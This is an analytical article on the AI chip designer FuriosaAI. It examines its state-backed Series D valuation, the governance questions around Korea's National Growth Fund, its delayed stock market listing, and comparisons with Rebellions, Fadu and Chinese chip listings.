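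Foreign investors put in $110 million, but this was a weak market test of FuriosaAI's price. The state had already promised about half the money in the round, which greatly reduced the risk that the company would run out of funds. The obvious comparison for FuriosaAI's 3 trillion won valuation was Rebellions' 2.7 trillion, which the fund had also helped to set. At 3.8 trillion won, FuriosaAI was worth about 660 times its 2025 revenue, so investors were clearly paying for future sales. The state may have accepted a higher price than a private buyer would because it also wanted a domestic chip industry.

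On 8 October, three weeks before the closing, members of the National Assembly questioned the commission about how the fund makes decisions. Park Jun-tae, of the opposition People Power Party, objected that the committee had approved all 30 investment proposals it reviewed and that some of its members had direct interests in companies receiving money, according to Newsway's *국민성장펀드 투자심의 공정성 논란* (2026). Lee Eog-weon answered that the fund had review procedures and safeguards against conflicts of interest, and promised to take more care. 김 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 200조로 덩치 키우는 국민성장펀드…심의·쏠림·손실보전 '논란'*, also reported accusations of favours to particular companies and criticism of how the fund covers losses.

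The committee's approval of all 30 proposals doesn't prove that it approves them without scrutiny, because officials may drop weak ones before they reach it. The potential for conflicts of interest is clearer, because the same few institutions appear on several sides of these deals. Mirae Asset's securities company advised FuriosaAI on the Series D, while the Mirae Asset group led the private investment in Rebellions and joined the one in Upstage. The group's chairman also took part in the fund's launch ceremony. None of this is improper in itself, but it gives the public good reason to ask for the committee's valuation work, especially for a company whose price tripled in 15 months.

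If FuriosaAI's shares became worthless, the three state institutions would lose 420 billion won of taxpayers' money, or about 8,000 won ($6) for each person in South Korea. They would gain the same amount if the shares doubled in price.

The fund has also concentrated its direct investments. Edaily reported on 30 November that FuriosaAI and Rebellions together received 620 billion won, 40.4% of the direct investment that the fund's state-financed part approved in 2026. It also reported doubts about whether their valuations could rise much further. The two companies compete for the same Korean customers, engineers and memory. Backing both makes sense if the aim is to have at least one successful chipmaker. If each had a 30% chance of success, independent of the other, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 51%. But a fall in demand for inference chips or a better product from Nvidia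 would hurt both, so the real benefit of the second investment is smaller.

Samil PwC suggested mergers as a quicker way to build stronger chip companies, and Rebellions merged with another Korean chip designer, Sapeon, in 2024. Combining Rebellions with FuriosaAI would be harder because their architectures, compilers and foundries differ. Their new valuations also make it harder to agree on how to split ownership of the combined company.

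The fund plans to supply 40 trillion won in 2027, far more than in 2026. Edaily's *내년 40조 푸는 국민성장펀드…투자처·수익성 확보 비상* (2026) reported growing calls for it to settle its investment principles before it expands. For FuriosaAI, this could mean another large investor for the third-generation chip, or a state shareholder under pressure to show a profit.

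## The planned stock market listing and the company's accounts

FuriosaAI's shareholders, including the state, will find it much easier to sell their shares once the company goes public. In January 2026 a listing looked possible in 2027, but by July the expected date was the second half of 2028. FuriosaAI has not announced an exchange. Its 2025 revenue was only about $4 million, so the price of its shares at listing will depend mostly on how many RNGD cards customers buy before then.

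### From 2027 to the second half of 2028

| Report in 2026 | Expected listing | Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, 19 January | As early as 2027 | Not given |
| KoreaTechDesk, 25 January | 2027 | Undecided, Nasdaq possible |
| KoreaTechDesk, 28 February | 2027 or 2028 | Not given |
| ETNews, 28 July | Second half of 2028 | Not given |

Bloomberg's sources, in the report carried by BusinessWorld, gave only the earliest possible listing date, so the plan may have slipped less than the table suggests. But the new date is still at least 18 months after the start of 2027. *AI 반도체 유니콘… 상장 속도 늦춘다* (2026), an article in the Korean technology newspaper ETNews, attributes the new date to industry sources. The same article predicted that investors would pay in the Series D money by early August, but the round closed almost three months later. If the listing date is equally optimistic, a 2029 listing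 is quite possible.

When the round closed in October, 전 described FuriosaAI's plans for RNGD and its successor but did not mention a listing, so the listing date given in July is still the most recent. The company has not announced an application to any exchange, which is to be expected because a company that wants to list in autumn 2028 would normally apply that spring. Morgan Stanley and Mirae Asset Securities advised on the private round, and FuriosaAI would still have to appoint banks for the IPO.

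FuriosaAI may well need another private funding round before it lists, because the listing is two years away and its research plan will cost at least a trillion won. Korean reports nonetheless often call the Series D a "pre-IPO" round, a term for the last private round before a listing.

ETNews attributed the delay to the gap between the chip companies' revenue and their valuations. A company that lists before it has proven sales may have to accept a lower price than its private investors paid. An unnamed person in the investment industry told the newspaper that the companies seemed to expect a better price once their revenue had grown or they were close to breaking even. An ETNews editorial published the same day approved of the decision to wait.

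Waiting would also change which accounts investors see. If FuriosaAI listed in mid-2027, its latest full-year figures would be for 2026, when it planned to produce 20,000 cards, most of them without a known buyer. If it listed in the second half of 2028, they would be for 2027, when it plans to produce more than 40,000. If those cards sell, the company will have a much stronger case. But by then four years will have passed since RNGD was unveiled, and the third-generation chip will be at the sample stage at best, with no sales.

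### Revenue and losses

FuriosaAI's revenue for 2025 was small even by the standards of Korean AI chip start-ups. The revenue figures and valuations below come from ETNews:

| Company | Revenue in 2025 (billion won) | Valuation in July 2026 (billion won) | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuriosaAI | 5.7 | 3,400 | about 600 |
| Rebellions | 32 | about 3,000 | about 94 |
| DeepX | 3.3 | about 2,850 | about 860 |

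These ratios are a poor guide to whether the price is right, because FuriosaAI had no mass-produced RNGD cards to sell in 2025, but they show how much of the valuation depends on sales that had not yet happened.

Financial News reported that the company was still making losses in June 2026. Salaries alone give a rough minimum for its 2025 loss. If each of the roughly 140 people it employed early that year cost $150,000, the total was $21 million, about five times revenue. The company also had to pay for design software, test chips and its first production order, so the real loss was probably much larger.

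Readers of FuriosaAI's future accounts should look at the operating loss before the net loss. 문 reported that the Export-Import Bank bought redeemable convertible preferred shares. Under the international accounting rules that Korean listed companies follow, these shares often count as debt because the holder can ask for the money back. If the company's value rises, the right to convert them into ordinary shares becomes more valuable, and the company records the increase as a loss. If that right goes from $50 million to $150 million, for example, the company reports a $100 million loss although it has spent nothing. Start-ups usually have these shares converted before they list, which removes the problem.

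### What 20,000 or 40,000 cards would bring in

FuriosaAI does not publish a price for RNGD, so the table uses three assumed averages. It also assumes that every card sells:

| Average price per card | Revenue from 20,000 cards | Revenue from 40,000 cards | $2.9 billion ÷ revenue from 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $100 million | $200 million | 14.5 |
| $10,000 | $200 million | $400 million | 7.3 |
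| $15,000 | $300 million | $600 million | 4.8 |

The middle row is the most useful because RNGD, if priced above about $12,300, would deliver fewer tokens per dollar than Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000. FuriosaAI would then have to rely on customers whose electricity supply is limited.

Revenue of $400 million would be almost a hundred times the 2025 figure, but it would not make FuriosaAI very profitable. If each card costs $5,000 to make, 40,000 cards leave $200 million after production costs. Salaries for 200 people take $30 million of that. If FuriosaAI spreads Broadcom's estimated fee over two years, it takes another $75 million to $110 million a year. That leaves a profit of $60 million to $95 million, and the $2.9 billion valuation would be 30 to 48 times that. FuriosaAI would have to sell between 21,000 and 28,000 cards to break even. The actual break-even point is higher because this calculation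 leaves out foreign offices and all other research costs.

Nexithon Technologies' *FuriosaAI's $620M Bet* (2026) argues that the valuation assumes the planned shipments will arrive, not that the chip is faster than Nvidia's. That is mostly right, but even if TSMC and ASUS deliver all 40,000 cards on time, FuriosaAI could still have a bad year if too few customers pay for them.

To earn 20% a year for two years rather than just break even, the investors who bought shares in October need the company to be worth about $4.2 billion before the IPO brings in new money. At 7.3 times revenue, that would take sales of about $575 million, or about 57,000 cards at $10,000 each. FuriosaAI's 2027 plan falls well short of supporting that valuation unless buyers pay more per card or public investors accept a higher multiple because they expect a lot from the third-generation chip.

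### Listing in South Korea

South Korea has two main stock markets, KOSPI for larger companies and KOSDAQ for smaller and younger ones. The Korea Exchange runs both. Neither requires a profit from every company:

- KOSPI has accepted companies on size alone since 2021, if their expected market value is at least 1 trillion won. They also need at least 30 billion won of equity, which is what remains of a company's assets after its debts.
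- KOSPI also accepts a company with annual revenue of 100 billion won and a market value of 200 billion won.
- KOSDAQ has a technology track, on which outside agencies grade a company's technology and its chances in the market. The usual minimum is an A from one agency and a BBB from another, though companies in strategic fields may need only one grade.

FuriosaAI's October valuation is almost four times KOSPI's 1 trillion won valuation threshold for listing, so the formal minimums are unlikely to prevent it from listing. To meet the revenue test instead, the company would have to sell about 7,600 cards at $10,000 each.

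The exchange first reviews whether the business can last and whether outside shareholders would be treated fairly. This officially takes about 45 working days but often takes longer. The company then files a prospectus with the Financial Supervisory Service, the state agency that oversees financial firms and disclosure. If the agency finds that the prospectus doesn't adequately explain the share price, it can demand corrections, and the waiting period starts again.

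Forecasts matter here because a company without profits has no current earnings to base a price on. For example, a hypothetical chip designer forecasts a profit of 100 billion won two years from now. Its banks discount this by 20% a year, which gives 69 billion won today. If similar listed companies trade at 30 times earnings, the company is worth about 2.1 trillion won, and the banks then lower the price to attract buyers. If the actual profit is half the forecast, the same calculation gives half the value. The choice of "similar" companies matters nearly as much, and banks have an incentive to choose ones that trade at high multiples of earnings.

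Korean rules also stop some existing shareholders from selling immediately after a listing. A company's largest shareholder must keep its shares for six months after a KOSPI listing, or a year after a listing on KOSDAQ's technology track. Venture investors who bought shares less than two years before the listing application must wait a month after a KOSDAQ listing to sell. On KOSPI, new shares issued to selected investors within a year of the application usually can't be sold for at least six months after the listing.

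If FuriosaAI applied in spring 2028, the Series D investors would have held their shares for about 18 months. They might then be free to sell on the first day of trading on KOSPI, or after a month on KOSDAQ. The banks would probably ask them to agree to wait longer, since buyers do not want 21% of a company coming onto the market in its first week. The National Growth Fund alone owns almost 10%.

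### Why Fadu made Korean reviewers stricter

Fadu is a Korean fabless company that designs controllers, the chips that manage data on solid-state drives. It listed on KOSDAQ in August 2023 at 31,000 won a share, which gave it a market value of about 1.5 trillion won. Its prospectus forecast sales of about 120 billion won for that year.

In November Fadu reported third-quarter sales of about 320 million won. Investors also learned that second-quarter sales had been just 59 million won (about $45,000). That quarter had ended more than a month before the shares began trading, but the prospectus included results only up to March. The shares lost almost half their value within days. Fadu blamed a sudden halt in customers' orders and denied misleading anyone. The Financial Supervisory Service investigated and referred the case to prosecutors in 2024.

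The agency now requires companies to include provisional monthly results in the prospectus up to shortly before the offering, so a collapse in the latest quarter is harder to miss. Companies also have to explain the assumptions behind their forecasts in more detail and later report how far the results differed. Banks have to document how they checked the figures. The exchange became more cautious too, particularly about companies on the technology track.

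A reviewer who remembers Fadu would probably look first at FuriosaAI's signed orders, and would probably question a forecast that counted all the cards planned for the Stockholm data centre as sales. Those 8,800 cards would be worth $88 million at $10,000 each, but the companies involved still had validation work to do when they announced the project. Even the $18 million in sales from the first 1,800 cards would move to the following year if construction ran late.

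FuriosaAI would have one advantage over Fadu: by the second half of 2028, it should have more than two years of RNGD sales that reviewers could compare with its earlier plans. If sales are poor, that record will make an optimistic forecast very hard to defend.

### Listing in the United States

KoreaTechDesk wrote in January that FuriosaAI had not decided where to list and that Nasdaq was possible. American investors know AI chips well and have more money to invest than Korean investors, so a US listing could bring a higher price.

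A company can join Nasdaq's top tier without profits or much revenue if it has a market value of at least $160 million, total assets of $80 million and equity of $55 million. A separate test requires a market value of $850 million and revenue of $90 million, equivalent to selling 9,000 RNGD cards at $10,000 each. With $620 million of new money, FuriosaAI should meet the first test easily, provided its preferred shares count as equity when it lists.

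The US regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, checks whether a prospectus discloses what investors need to know. It does not assess the quality of the technology or the price. Companies seldom publish sales forecasts in an IPO prospectus because US law gives forecasts some protection from lawsuits, but not in IPOs. Investors instead rely heavily on estimates from banks' analysts. If a prospectus is misleading, shareholders can sue the company, its directors and its banks. A Korean reviewer may stop a weak forecast before the offering, while in the United States penalties usually come afterwards. Early investors generally agree with the banks to hold their shares for 180 days after the IPO.

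A US prospectus would normally name any customer FuriosaAI depends on heavily, and most of the company's recent orders are not public. When Cerebras first applied for a US listing, in September 2024, it disclosed that one customer, G42 of Abu Dhabi, had accounted for 87% of its revenue in the first half of that year. G42 was also an investor, and a US security review of its stake held up the listing. Cerebras withdrew the application in October 2025, just after raising $1.1 billion privately. FuriosaAI is a Korean company, so a foreign stake would not raise the same problem for it.

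Few Korean companies have taken this route. 삼정KPMG's *미국 IPO 시장 동향과 국내 기업의 미국시장 상장* (2025) counted 25 that listed on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange between 1994 and 2024. Most of the earlier ones were already listed in Korea and used depositary receipts, which are certificates that an American bank issues against shares it holds. Direct listings are more recent. DeepX has considered combining a Korean IPO with a secondary US listing, according to S&P Global's *DeepX considers public listing in South Korea, secondary listing in US*.

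FuriosaAI could do the same, though it would have to satisfy two regulators and pay for two sets of lawyers. Its largest new investor, the National Growth Fund, may also want it to list in Korea rather than only in New York, because the government created the fund to strengthen Korean industry.

### Rebellions will probably go first

Rebellions, the Korean chip designer that the fund backed two months before FuriosaAI, plans to list in the first half of 2027. Its chief executive, Sunghyun Park, said in July that the company was working with JPMorgan and Samsung Securities and now had real revenue, according to 界面's *三星电子支持的韩国AI芯片创企Rebellions计划明年在韩IPO* (2026). Newsquawk's *Rebellions, the AI chip firm with backing from Samsung Electronics*, relaying CNBC, reported that Park was leaning towards KOSPI over KOSDAQ. By late July, ETNews was reporting that the company planned to list on KOSPI.

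Rebellions has also moved its listing date. There had been talk of a listing in 2026, and ETNews reported that the company would apply to the exchange by the end of that year. Before the shares go on sale, it wants to start mass production of its second-generation inference chip, Rebel100, and deliver it to customers. It is trying to do this within months, while FuriosaAI has given itself two years.

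Wang (2026), in *Rebellions' IPO plan tests market appetite for inference chips*, calls Rebellions' listing a test of whether public investors will share private investors' enthusiasm for such chips. ETNews put Rebellions' valuation at about 3 trillion won in July. If public investors pay more, FuriosaAI's valuation of 3.8 trillion won will look reasonable, and its banks will have a Korean company to compare it with. If Rebellions has to accept less, the Series D investors in FuriosaAI will have reason to worry about their own price.

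FuriosaAI and Rebellions should be compared on current revenue. If Rebellions had sales of 100 billion won and public investors valued it at 3 trillion won, it would trade at 30 times sales. At the same multiple, FuriosaAI would need sales of about 127 billion won to justify a valuation of 3.8 trillion won. That is only about 9,600 cards at $10,000 each. At 10 times sales, FuriosaAI would need to sell almost 29,000 cards.

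Rebellions' listing could be a poor guide to FuriosaAI's because the two companies differ. Rebellions had more than five times FuriosaAI's revenue in 2025, and its shareholders include Samsung and Arm. Its chips are also made in Korea, which may appeal to local investors. The two listings could be more than a year apart, and a new Nvidia chip or a fall in AI spending could change the market in between.

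Upstage, whose language model runs on RNGD to produce Daum's search summaries, may add to the supply of new shares. It planned to list in Korea no later than the first half of 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Upstage Hires KB Securities, Mirae for Korea IPO* (2025). Korean funds that want to own some AI stocks could buy shares in both companies before FuriosaAI is ready. Listing later gives FuriosaAI more evidence about prices, but the keenest buyers may have already spent their money.

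### AI chip designers that have already listed

China has the longest record of public investors buying shares in specialised AI chip companies. Cambricon, which designs chips for both training and inference, listed in Shanghai in July 2020 while making large losses. It sold its shares at 64.39 yuan, and they closed the first day at 212.40. In 2022 they fell below 50, so first-day buyers had lost about three-quarters of their money. Chinese demand for AI chips then rose sharply. Cambricon's revenue for the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times that of a year earlier, and in August 2025 its shares passed 1,500 yuan.

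Investors could learn very little about any of this from the listing price. Cambricon's history suggests that FuriosaAI could survive a disappointing first two years if it has enough cash to last until demand next rises. But early Cambricon shareholders who had to sell in 2022 did badly, and a state fund under pressure to show a profit might be in the same position.

More recent Chinese listings began just as strongly. Moore Threads, a GPU designer, rose from 114.28 to 600.50 yuan on its first day in Shanghai in December 2025. Biren, another GPU company, gained 76% on its first day in Hong Kong the following month. Such jumps please new shareholders, but they mean the company could have sold its shares for more, and FuriosaAI would gain only publicity from one.

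FuriosaAI is unlikely to attract the same enthusiasm, because it lacks the large, partly protected home market that Cambricon and its Chinese competitors have. American export controls restrict what Nvidia can sell in China, and the Chinese government encourages buyers to choose domestic chips. South Korea is a much smaller market, and a bank in Seoul that is unhappy with RNGD's price or software can buy from Nvidia instead.
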